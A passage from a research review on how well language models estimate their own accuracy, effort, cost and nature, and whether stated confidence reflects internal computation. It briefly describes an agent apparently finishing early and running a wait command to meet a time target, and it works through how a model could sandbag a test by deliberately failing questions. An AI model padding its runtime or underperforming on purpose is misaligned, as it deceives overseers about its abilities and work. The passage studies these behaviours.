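2. Give each range a miss score. If the truth is outside, the score is its distance from the nearer end. If it is inside, the score is minus that distance. With a truth of 8, the range 4 to 6 scores 2 and the range 3 to 9 scores −1.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th.
4. Move both ends of every new range outward by that amount. If the 90th score is 1.5, a new range of 4 to 6 becomes 2.5 to 7.5. If it is negative, the ranges shrink.

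The 90th score is the right one because a new question of the same kind adds a hundredth score, which is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the widened range contains the true value. In general, for $n$ questions the method takes the score in position $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up. The argument doesn't require the model to be well calibrated or the errors to follow a bell curve.

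On FermiEval, the adjustment brought coverage close to the requested levels and lowered the average Winkler score by 25% at the 90% level and 59% at the 99% level. Hobor and colleagues multiplied the width of each range instead of adding a fixed amount, which makes more sense when questions use different units. Most of their groups came close to 95% coverage. But they had at most 30 calibration questions for each combination of model, effort level and dataset, so their correction usually depended on the single worst error. Guaranteeing 95% coverage with a finite range requires at least 19 calibration questions, but they flagged a group as too small only if it had fewer than 15.

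Ranges with adequate coverage can be very wide. GPT-4o mini's adjusted 99% ranges on FermiEval still had an average score of 109. Ranges spanning 60 powers of ten would score 60 if they always contained the answer. In *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied conformal methods to models that grade text. When GPT-4o mini rated solutions to math problems from 1 to 5, one method covered about 96% of the human ratings, but its ranges were 3.5 points wide on average. The widest possible range is 4 points, so these ranges give very little information about the quality of any solution.

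The guarantee also applies only to average coverage on similar questions. Coverage of 90% overall could mean 100% on easy questions and 80% on hard ones, and the method doesn't identify which kind a new question is. The average is also taken over possible sets of calibration questions, so any particular set of 99 could easily produce true coverage of 87% or 93%.

Sheng and colleagues state that the guarantee requires the calibration questions and the new ones to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. The guarantee no longer holds if the questions change. In Qin and Andriushchenko's test, for example, a correction fitted to answers between 1 and 10 would probably be too small for answers above 100,000, where the original ranges missed the true value far more often. A new topic, a new prompt or an updated model can cause the same problem,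 and fixing it requires fresh questions with known answers.

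## Estimates of a model's own performance, effort and nature

Some of the numbers a model reports are about itself, such as how many questions it will get right, how long a job will take it, or how likely it is to be conscious. A forecast made before a task can use only the task description and what the model has learned about its own abilities. An estimate made afterwards can also use the record of the work, so it should be more accurate. A claim about a lasting trait, such as "I refuse one request in twenty", is not about a particular occasion, and there is no agreed way to measure some traits.

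### Predicted and remembered test scores

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) gave people and chatbots the same tests. In 2024, participants guessed what hand-drawn sketches depicted. They tried five for practice, saw the right answers and predicted their score on the next 20. After guessing those without feedback, they estimated how many they had got right. In early 2025 the researchers repeated the procedure with 22 trivia questions, each with two possible answers. The table gives average scores.

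| Test | Participant | Predicted | Actual | Estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | People | 13.10 | 12.38 | 12.87 |
| 20 sketches | ChatGPT-4 | 13.23 | 12.50 | 16.07 |
| 20 sketches | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.03 | 0.93 | 14.40 |
| 22 trivia questions | People | 11.15 | 11.52 | 9.69 |
| 22 trivia questions | ChatGPT-4o | 17.14 | 13.81 | 17.21 |
| 22 trivia questions | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.76 | 9.82 | 16.47 |
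| 22 trivia questions | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14.11 | 16.16 | 15.06 |
| 22 trivia questions | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.76 | 13.16 | 13.69 |

Gemini predicted a score of 10 on the sketches, got almost all of them wrong, and then raised its estimate. It made the prediction even though it had just seen the answers to five practice sketches, on which it presumably did about as badly. On the trivia, it estimated a score of 16 but scored below 11, the score expected from flipping a coin.

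*AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, a summary by Bittel at Carnegie Mellon University, describes only the humans as able to adjust their expectations afterwards. That fits the results for the sketches but not for the trivia, where the average error in people's estimates was 3.51 questions beforehand and 3.72 afterwards, while Sonnet's fell from 2.15 to 1.44 and Haiku's from 2.50 to 2.07. Sonnet also underestimated its score both times. So even among these chatbots, which are now old, some estimated their performance more accurately afterwards.

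A model can misjudge its total score and still report useful confidence in individual answers. ChatGPT-4 overestimated the number of sketches it had recognized by 3.6, but its confidence in each guess distinguished correct guesses from incorrect ones about as well as people's did, with an AUROC of 0.76 compared with 0.79 for people.

### Agents forecasting their own success

Newer models often work as agents, using tools to carry out a task over many steps. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software problems. Other agents built on the same model then estimated the chance of success. One group saw only the task and the existing code, another saw the finished code change (the patch), and a third received the patch with instructions to look for bugs before giving an estimate.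 None could run the tests.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate before the attempt | Estimate from the patch | Estimate after a bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Always stating each model's actual success rate would give Brier scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. The best of the three estimates for each model scored worse, at 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26. The comparison is a little unfair because nobody told the agents how hard the test was. Some overconfidence is expected on tasks that usually end in failure, because of the hard-easy effect, but that doesn't justify an average estimate of 99% before any work has started.

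Seeing the patch did not help the agents tell successes from failures. AUROC was slightly lower with the patch than without it for all three models, though the differences were small and could be due to chance. In one case, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because a solution would need an exact setting name that was hard to find. An agent that saw the patch judged its logic sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

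Searching for bugs lowered every model's average estimate, but lower estimates look better calibrated on a hard test whether or not the agent has found any bugs. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates dropped almost equally on successful and failed patches (11 and 12 points), so they became lower but hardly better at separating the two. Opus 4.5's estimates dropped 8 points on successful patches and 16 on failed ones, and Gemini's dropped 5 and 18. The larger drops on failed patches suggest that the search found real faults, but with 100 tasks the differences were not statistically significant.

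### Learning from experience

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 software tasks and asked them after every tool call to forecast whether they would succeed. All were overconfident, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose, more slowly, on tasks they failed. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

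Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend when agents reviewed attempts that were a quarter, half and three-quarters complete. Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, ending below its actual success rate. The decline did not help identify failing attempts, because confidence fell slightly more on the attempts that succeeded. Barkan's agents judged their own work, whereas these agents reviewed attempts by others, which may have looked bad simply because they were unfinished. The tasks and model versions also differed.

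In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that controlled a character in simulated homes. For example, in the task "put the key on the table", picking up the key counts as progress and dropping it as a setback. The simulator sometimes made an action fail, or undid an earlier step, without sending an error message. As the work went on, the models predicted the final outcome more accurately but increasingly overestimated how much they had done so far. They often reported progress when nothing had changed, and missed setbacks. They may have been counting the actions they had taken instead of checking the results.

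Feedback on earlier tasks helps some models. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine coding contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. A model with probability $p$ of success has expected earnings of $p-(1-p)=2p-1$ dollars, so it should accept only when $p$ is above one half. The researchers chose contracts so that each model could complete about half of them and would earn nothing on average by accepting them all.

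Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned roughly nothing. Sonnet's confidence had already contained some information about which tasks it could do, and Sonnet could profit from that information once it stopped accepting nearly every offer. It had not become better at telling which tasks it could do. After failing about half the time, all the models still forecast success rates above 50%. The researchers had switched off hidden reasoning so that models could not solve a task before forecasting, and the result may not hold for models that reason first.

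Other attempts to improve forecasts have had mixed results. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents were overconfident on average when predicting the scores their own work would receive. More information reduced the error, but more reasoning made almost no difference. In one check before training, the agent in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) forecast exactly 0.50 after its first step on all 64 tasks. Training on the outcomes of its attempts raised the AUROC of these early forecasts from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70.

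### Time and token costs

Agents usually overestimate how long tasks will take them. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three recent agents to forecast how many minutes each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed separate runs with no deadline. The last column gives the typical factor by which forecasts were too high or too low, so forecasting 30 minutes for a 10-minute task counts the same as forecasting 10 minutes for a 30-minute task.

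| Agent | Median forecast | Median runtime | Forecasts that were too long | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 63% | 2.6× |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 66% | 2.9× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | 83% | 3.8× |

When one task took Sol ten times as long as another, its forecast for the longer task was typically about eight times as long. Most of Sol's error was a consistent overestimate by a factor of about three, so a user could improve its forecasts by dividing them by three.

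People tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. Models may overestimate because their training text mostly records how long work takes people. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) supports this explanation with tasks that a model finishes in a single response. GPT-5 and GPT-4o typically forecast four to six times too long, giving tens of seconds or minutes for tasks that took a few seconds. But newer models don't simply repeat human durations. In a preliminary test by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, Fable 5 estimated that a skilled professional would take about four times as long as it would.

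After finishing a task, agents can accurately report how long it took if they can see timestamps. On 23 tasks, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and other time cues from the record, Sol's estimates were off by a factor of 5.38, and those of Fable 5.1 and Astra by about 2.6. Much of the increase in Sol's error came from short questions. The accurate estimates therefore came from the time cues in the record rather than an internal sense of time.

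Providers charge for agents by the number of tokens they read and write. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to forecast both numbers for 500 software problems, and each agent could inspect the code first. All eight systematically underestimated their token use, and the correlation between forecast and actual use never exceeded 0.39.

The largest errors were in input tokens, which grow in a way that is easy to overlook. At each round the agent rereads everything so far. If every round adds 2,000 tokens to the record, 50 rounds produce only 100,000 tokens of new text, but the total input is

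$$2{,}000\times(1+2+\dots+50)=2{,}550{,}000$$

A cost forecast based on the amount of text to be read would be about 25 times too low. Even a forecaster that understood this perfectly would make large errors, because an agent's most expensive run on a problem typically cost twice as much as its cheapest.

Forecasting also uses tokens. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens on the forecast as on the task, while GPT-5.2 used under 6% as many and was about as accurate as most of the other models. Bai and colleagues think such forecasts could still warn users about unusually expensive jobs. *TokenCast* (2026) predicts an agent's remaining token use from data on the run so far, without asking a language model for the estimate.

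### Predictions of behavior

A researcher can check a model's claim that it would refuse a request four times in five by sending the request a hundred times and counting the refusals. Barkan and colleagues mention two earlier studies, by Binder and colleagues and by Laine and colleagues, of whether models can predict their own behavior in given situations. In a third study, Betley and colleagues trained models to have particular traits and tested whether the models could describe them.

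A model can predict its own behavior correctly without self-knowledge. Most assistants refuse to help build a bomb, so a model could predict its own refusal from training text about assistants in general. A fairer test also has a second model predict the first one's behavior from the same examples. If the first model predicts better, it may have information about itself that the second lacks.

Models can also control a behavior that they predict badly. Astra's forecasts of its runtime were typically off by a factor of 2.9, but when Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told it how long to work, it missed by a factor of only 1.18. It could check the time and adjust as it worked. In 14 of the 158 runs that the researchers reviewed, though, Astra appeared to finish early and then ran a command to wait.

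Controlling a test score is harder because the agent gets no such feedback. Barkan and colleagues point out that a model trying to hide its ability by scoring exactly 60 out of 100 would need to predict which questions it can answer. If it predicts 90% accuracy on the questions it attempts, it might attempt 67 and deliberately fail the rest. If its actual accuracy is 70%, it will score about 47. An overconfident model would therefore score below its target, perhaps by enough to be noticeable.

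### Numbers without a known truth

In the 2026 system card published with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that the model, across a variety of prompts, gave itself a 15–20% probability of being conscious. The model also expressed uncertainty about where this figure came from and whether it was valid.

For later models, the published figures are mostly probabilities of being a *moral patient*, a being whose interests matter for their own sake. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model gave a higher probability than its predecessors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, puts it at 41%, up from 24% for Claude Mythos. *Section 5*, an outside summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, gives a range of 5–40%. These figures don't form a trend with the earlier 15–20% because they are answers to a different question.

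Probability estimates about a model's own nature can't be graded the way confidence in trivia answers can. Nobody knows the right answer for any language model, so there is no set of similar questions on which to compare an estimate of 20% with an observed frequency. Learning the answer for Opus 4.6 alone would provide only one outcome, which is too few to test calibration.

A model's stated probability that it is conscious could come from published arguments by philosophers and scientists, figures in the training text, or training on how to discuss the subject. It would be based on observation only if the model had some way of observing its own consciousness. Asking the model about a different model with a similar design would help to distinguish these possibilities. If it gives the other model the same probability as itself, for the same reasons, its figure probably rests on general arguments.

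Ratings of preferences and mood are partly testable. Anthropic found that Opus 5's ratings of how it felt about its circumstances were among the highest and most consistent of any model it had evaluated. Researchers can't check such a rating against a known level of contentment, but they can test whether a model that reports disliking a kind of task avoids it when given a choice. Opus 4.6 did sometimes avoid long manual counting, which is evidence of a behavioral tendency whether or not the model feels anything.

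### Coherence tests

Even without a known truth, researchers can test whether a model's numbers are consistent with one another.

*Stability* means that an answer stays about the same when the question is reworded without changing its meaning. In *Asking AI models to estimate the probability of their own consciousness*, an undated set of repeated trials, Claude 3 Haiku gave 50–99% in one run and 50–90% in another. The ranges were similar, but one justification began with the complexity of the model's architecture and the other with the complexity of the human brain.

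*Additivity* requires the probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities to add up, so a claim and its negation must total 100%. Suppose a model states 20% for "I am conscious" and, in a separate conversation, 90% for "I am not conscious." These total 110%, so at least one must be wrong. Someone who treated them as fair prices would pay $0.20 and $0.90 for two tickets, each paying $1 if its claim is true, and would lose ten cents whether or not the model is conscious.

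Related questions also constrain each other. If $C$ stands for being conscious and $M$ for being a moral patient, then

$$P(M)=P(M\mid C)\,P(C)+P(M\mid \text{not }C)\,\bigl(1-P(C)\bigr)$$

Suppose a model puts $P(C)$ at 20% and is sure that every conscious being is a moral patient. It can consistently put $P(M)$ at 41% only if it gives a being without consciousness about a 26% chance of being a moral patient, since 0.20 + 0.26 × 0.80 is about 0.41. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic attributes Opus 5's high figure to the model's view that it could deserve moral consideration even without consciousness.

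*Resistance to leading questions* is harder to judge. Mowshowitz writes that Opus 5's figure fell to 15–35% after Anthropic gave it a draft of the system card and extensive internal documents, and compares this to stacking the deck. But a reasonable person also revises an estimate after reading relevant evidence. A better test would change only the questioner's tone or apparent hopes, which should not affect the answer. *Model Evaluations & Welfare*, a handout for clients, quotes an assessment of Claude that found that its stances on consciousness shifted dramatically with the conversation.

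Failing one of these tests shows that something is wrong with the numbers, but numbers that pass them all can still be wrong. Stating $q$ for "conscious" and $1-q$ for "not conscious" is additive for any $q$ between 0 and 1, so additivity cannot distinguish 1% from 99%. A program that printed "17%" in reply to every wording of the question would be stable. Similarly, an agent that stated a 73% chance of success and a 27% chance of failure on every SWE-bench Pro task would be coherent, and only the test results would reveal that it succeeded 35% of the time.

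Training can also directly make a model's answers consistent. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, Mowshowitz argues that Claude Opus 4.7 answers questions about its welfare as if it had been trained on how to answer them. If so, consistent answers across many prompts would show that the training had worked, but the consistency would not make them better evidence about the model's welfare.

### Arguments for and against asking

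Robert Long, a philosopher who directs Eleos AI Research, thinks researchers should ask models about their experience but treat the answers with caution. One reason, according to *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle*, is that the answers could become more meaningful as models become more capable. Another is that asking now sets a precedent in case AI does become conscious. Anthropic considers interviews imperfect but valuable for good-faith cooperation with models. Asking each new model the same question can also reveal an unexpected change, which gives researchers a reason to look for its cause.

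The article on Long's views compares a developer asking its model about itself to a pastry chef asking a croissant whether it is flaky. The developer shapes what the model says about itself, just as the chef made the croissant. *Claude and Performative Uncertainty* makes a related objection to training models to profess uncertainty about their consciousness. It argues that this uncertainty is feigned if the model's underlying belief is that it is conscious or that it isn't.

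Mowshowitz welcomes higher figures when models estimate the chance that they are conscious. He thinks models have good reason to report that they are conscious, whether or not they are, so a low figure suggests that someone has stopped them from doing so. But this reasoning also undermines high figures, because people wrote most of the training text and describe their experiences in the first person. A model could learn to do the same without having any experiences, so neither a high nor a low figure is much evidence of whether it is conscious.

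The concern that Claude Opus 5 expressed most often was about the integrity of its self-reports, and it often said that it cannot introspect reliably. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos*, describes Claude Mythos 5 as heavily skeptical of its self-reports as well. These disclaimers are also self-reports, and training may have shaped them in the same way.

Asking a model for estimates about itself is much easier to justify when the estimates can later be checked. Users can compare a forecast of success, runtime or cost with the result, and even Sol's inflated time estimates become useful once a user knows to divide them by three. Researchers can't correct a stated 20% chance of being conscious in this way, but they would have more reason to take it seriously if the same model could accurately report other internal states that they can measure.

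## Whether a stated confidence reflects anything inside the model

Confidence in an answer is the best-studied case of a model reporting on its own internal state. Researchers can grade the answer, and in open models they can also read and alter the *activations*, the intermediate numbers the model computes at each token to predict the next one. This lets them test whether "90% sure" depends on anything the model computes about its answer or is only a phrase that fits the conversation.

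### Imitation or self-evaluation

One argument holds that a stated confidence only imitates how people talk:

1. A stated confidence is generated text, and models learn to generate text by predicting what people write.
2. The confidence people express in that text reflects how sure they were, not how often the model is right.
3. Next-word training does not reward the model for matching the number to its own reliability.
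4. The number therefore shows what a person might say after such an answer, and nothing about the model's chance of being right.

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) take this view in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, writing that when someone asks a model how confident it is, "the answer is more text". All three have ties to Duo Dimensio, a company building the kind of numerical model they recommend instead.

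The opposing argument starts from the model's activations:

1. The activations contain information about whether the answer is likely to be right.
2. The model computes every token from its activations, so a stated confidence can use that information.
3. If altering the relevant activations raises or lowers the stated confidence, the number does depend on them.
4. The number then reports an evaluation the model has made of its answer, though possibly a poor one.

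A stated confidence could reflect something inside the model even though it is generated text. A model's answer to 17 × 24 is also generated text, and the model still has to do some arithmetic to get it right reliably. How a model produces a confidence is an empirical question, and one way to investigate it is an experiment based on the third premise of the self-evaluation argument.

### Accurate numbers and faithful numbers

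A stated confidence is *accurate* if it matches how often the model is right, and *faithful* if it matches an estimate the model has made internally. Stephanie Lin and colleagues drew this distinction in 2022, warning that "a model could be calibrated by simply imitating a calibrated individual".

Suppose a model gets 70% of chemistry questions right and writes "70%" every time because it has picked up from exam forums that students report about that much confidence on such questions. Its stated confidence is accurate but not faithful, since it doesn't reflect the model's internal evaluation of its answers. A second model also gets 70% right, but it faithfully reports 95% because its internal evaluation treats its answers as nearly certain. The first model would have the lower expected calibration error (ECE), because ECE only compares stated confidence with results.

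Users mostly need a stated confidence to be accurate, but whether it reflects an internal evaluation becomes important when the questions change. A model that only imitates the 70% it saw on chemistry forums would keep writing 70% for questions much harder than any on the forums, while a model whose number follows an internal evaluation might lower it.

### Whether models have degrees of belief

A stated confidence can be faithful only if the model has an internal state for it to match, such as a degree of belief, which philosophers call a *credence*. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who call a model "75% confident" generally mean it literally. Many of these researchers want models to be honest about their internal states, not only to give useful numbers.

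It is harder to tell whether models have credences, or degrees of belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) identifies the main obstacle, which is that a model's probabilities concern the next token, while a credence concerns a proposition, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia. A probe trained on a model's activations can predict better than chance whether a sentence the model is processing is true, which is some evidence that the model has beliefs of a kind. But Keeling and Street point out that a probe could do the same if the model had desires that happened to correlate with the truth. Even if the model has a belief-like state, that state might not come in degrees. They conclude that credences in models are plausible but unproven.

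They also doubt that the usual methods would measure credences if they existed. A single stated confidence is a random draw from several numbers the model could have written. Asking a question a hundred times and counting the answers has another weakness, because the count depends on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. Suppose a model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Halving the temperature squares both numbers and rescales them, so the first becomes

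$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2+0.3^2}=\frac{0.49}{0.58}\approx 0.84$$

The same model would look 70% or 84% sure depending on the temperature the user chose. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, normally 1, but they add that nobody had described a mechanism by which a credence would affect the model's answers.

The missing mechanism is a more serious problem than the randomness. A thermometer with an erratic needle still measures temperature if heat moves the needle. To show that a stated confidence reflects something inside the model, researchers need to find an internal evaluation that affects the number.

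### How Gemma produces a confidence rating

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, looked for that mechanism in Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers. They showed Gemma trivia questions with its earlier answers and asked it to rate its confidence in each answer, using ten options from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Gemma had answered 77% of the questions correctly. Its ratings had an ECE of 0.12 and separated correct from incorrect answers moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.71.

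The experiments focus on the line break right after the answer and the colon at the very end of the prompt, where Gemma produces its rating. The request for a rating comes between the two. This type of language model can use only earlier text when processing a token, so its activations at the line break cannot depend on the request. If Gemma computes its confidence only after the request, altering the activations at the line break should not systematically change the rating.

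*Steering* adds a fixed pattern to the activations. To find the pattern, the researchers averaged Gemma's activations over 25 answers it had given very high confidence ratings and subtracted the average over 25 it had given very low ones. All 50 answers were correct, so the pattern could not simply reflect whether an answer was right. Adding the pattern at the line break raised the rating and subtracting it lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the effect peaked later, in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token after the line break or at the last token before the answer, where Gemma chooses the answer's first word. These results count against the idea that Gemma computes its confidence only when asked for it, and against the idea that it reads its confidence directly from the signals that produced the answer.

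In the *patching* experiment, the researchers replaced the answer with a meaningless average of other answers, and Gemma's rating fell to the lowest level. They then restored the original activations at one position at a time. Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. The line break therefore holds enough information to restore part of the rating even when the original answer is missing from the input.

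That information might still be a copy that Gemma never uses. *Noising* tests this by replacing the line break's activations with their average over 100 other questions, half rated high and half rated low. This made the ratings less stable, so Gemma does normally use this position. The effect on the ratings was only partial, which suggests that the information also reaches them by other routes.

The *swap* experiment indicates that the line break stores at least some information about confidence, not just an answer that Gemma evaluates later. The researchers copied line-break activations from one question to another, leaving the visible question and answer unchanged. Activations from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the rating of the low-confidence one. These shifts were larger than those from swaps between questions with similar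 ratings, which controlled for the general disruption of inserting activations from another question.

To trace how the evaluation reaches the final colon, the researchers blocked particular tokens from using information from others. Blocking the colon from using the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than in a control. With a short prompt, blocking the colon from using the line break changed about 21%. Blocking the line break from using the answer changed about 20%, with the effect appearing in earlier layers. The evaluation therefore seems to form at the line break and reach the colon later. With the original long prompt, however, blocking the direct path from the line break to the colon had no effect, probably because the hundred or so instruction tokens between them also pass the information along.

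### What the evaluation contains

If Gemma's confidence rating reflected only the probabilities of the tokens in its answer, those probabilities should predict the rating well. Six summaries of them, including their average and minimum, together explained 10% of the variation in the ratings. Adding the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. That share depends on how researchers fit the probe, and a different fit at the same position explained about 75% by itself.

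Kumaran and colleagues describe this as a sophisticated evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Their experiments support calling it an evaluation better than they support calling it sophisticated. Gemma's ratings separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well than its average token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75. Some of the additional information may therefore have little to do with correctness, and could include how famous the subject of the question is.

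They also conclude that models evaluate their answers automatically. But the prompt began by telling Gemma that it would see an answer it had given before, which may have encouraged it to evaluate that answer. The evidence shows that the evaluation comes before the request for a rating, but it doesn't show that the evaluation would occur in an ordinary conversation.

Most of the results also held for a numerical scale from 0 to 100, for math problems and for the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the swap produced only a trend that could be due to chance. Patching and swapping gave similar results in the reasoning model Magistral Small 24B, but noising the line break had no effect. Information about the model's confidence was also spread through its written reasoning, so it could probably recover the information from there.

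### Thirty models compared with their token probabilities

Stated confidence is often only weakly related to token probability. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on eight multiple-choice tasks. Each model rated its confidence from 0 to 10, and this rating was compared with the probability the model gave its chosen option. The average question-level correlation was only 0.135. A correlation that low means one number accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other.

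When the researchers averaged both measures for each combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation rose to 0.48, which makes the relationship look stronger than it is. Much of this correlation comes from post-trained models having higher values on both measures than base models. Among post-trained models alone, the correlation between the averages was about zero.

A low correlation between stated confidence and token probability does not rule out a close connection with another signal inside the model. Zhang and colleagues do not treat token probability as the model's true uncertainty. Gemma's ratings had only a modest correlation with token probability (about 0.3) but depended much more on other activations.

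Two signals can also agree without being accurate. On a task about humorous misspellings of names, models had fairly low accuracy, but the two signals were highly correlated. Zhang and colleagues suggest that both may have followed how familiar a name looked.

Stated confidence has been described as a *lossy channel*, meaning that it loses some of the information inside the model. If a model writes 9 or 10 after nearly every answer, very different internal states produce the same number, and using only a few round values makes this worse. The remaining information can still be useful. In a small test, GPT-4.1 nano answered each question 16 times, and a simple majority vote was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each vote by its stated confidence raised that to 78.3%, although the prompts also differed, so the weighting may not explain the whole gain.

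This study gives some support to the imitation view. Criticism, praise and even irrelevant text before the question all raised stated confidence and weakened its link with token probability, so stated confidence depends partly on the tone of the conversation. Instructing the model to report the probabilities in its final layer did not significantly strengthen the link.

### Whether models act on their confidence

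Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether confidence affects what models do as well as what they report, as beliefs do in people. They tested four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B. The models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then were given the same questions with an added option to decline.

Models tended to decline the questions on which their token probability had been low in the first round. Adding stated confidence, which the researchers collected separately, improved the prediction of which questions a model would decline. This held for all four models, even though stated confidence was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence may therefore contain information about what a model will do, beyond whether its answer is right. The researchers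 left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis because it declined only 4% of the time.

The researchers also steered Gemma. Raising its confidence made it decline less often, and lowering it had the opposite effect. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because they built the steering pattern by contrasting questions on which Gemma strongly preferred an answer to declining with questions on which it hardly did. Adding that pattern could directly increase its preference for answering, whatever happened to its confidence. The first-round measurements show only a correlation, but they avoid this problem because the models had no option to decline at that stage.

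### Different directions for accuracy and confidence

The Gemma experiments show that a stated confidence can reflect an internal evaluation. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they argue that a stated confidence still does not reflect the most useful information the model has.

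One study measured how often a model answered each question correctly over 50 attempts and trained a probe to predict this rate from the model's activations before it answered. In Qwen, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy. The researchers trained a second probe to predict the confidence the model stated when the prompt asked how likely it was to solve the problem and told it not to try. Each probe measures the activations along one direction. The *cosine* of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine stayed below 0.04, so the directions for accuracy and stated confidence were almost perpendicular.

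That figure alone proves little, because activations have thousands of dimensions, and two random directions in such a space usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. Perpendicular directions can also carry the same information. For example, if activations had only two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, that were equal for every question, a probe that read $x$ and a probe that read $y$ would have perpendicular directions but always agree.

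Miao and Ungar therefore ran stronger checks. After they removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy from the activations, a probe for stated confidence kept 96–99% of its explanatory power. The directions that predict accuracy and those that predict stated confidence do overlap slightly. The strongest correlation they could construct between the two sets was 0.40, and in most layers it was between 0.23 and 0.36.

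They also steered the models' confidence. On math problems, Llama's average confidence was 45% without steering and ranged from 18% to 86% with it, depending on the strength and sign of the added pattern. They then used the accuracy probe to choose a strength for each problem so that the stated confidence would match the probe's prediction. This cut ECE on math problems from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama, from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral and from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen.

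Miao and Ungar conclude that models are miscalibrated because they fail to read out information they contain. The correction shows that the activations contain usable information about accuracy. It is less clear whether the model itself had computed an estimate, since the probe was trained on the graded results of many attempts and could have built its own estimate from features such as a problem's topic or length. In the Gemma experiments, probes could decode confidence even at positions where steering had no effect, so finding information in a model does not establish that the model uses it.

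Their explanation of another result is doubtful. When the prompt asked only for a rating, a different method of finding the directions gave a cosine of up to +0.26. When it asked for a rating and a solution, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. They attribute this drop to reasoning interfering with confidence, but that prompt asked for the rating first, and they took the activations before the model had written anything, so there was no written reasoning to interfere. The change shows that the measured relationship depends heavily on the prompt and the method.

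### Components that raise confidence in wrong answers

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that make it confident in its wrong answers. Two models with 3 billion parameters answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers replaced each wrong answer in the conversation with the right one, as if the model had given it. They focused on cases where this sharply lowered the confidence rating, meaning that the model had rated its wrong answer higher than the right one.

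A small group of components, mostly in the middle and late layers, accounted for much of the difference. On a set of questions about less famous topics, weakening the effect of the top ten reduced ECE from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 for Llama. A similar correction worked on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

The correction that gave Llama a near-perfect ECE left it with a Brier score of 0.161. A slightly weaker correction gave a worse ECE, 0.06, but a better Brier score, 0.146. The answers were the same, so the stronger correction must have made the ratings worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

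The researchers then tested what the components respond to by replacing Qwen's answers with the correct answer, a plausible wrong answer or something unrelated. For example, Qwen had answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, and the replacements were "politician" (correct), "priest" (plausible but wrong) and "board game" (unrelated). The table gives the average change in the model's preference for high confidence numbers over low ones.

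| Replacement for the model's wrong answer | Change in preference | Top ten components shared with the main test |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | −8.5 | 10 |
| Right answer in other words | −8.2 | 9 |
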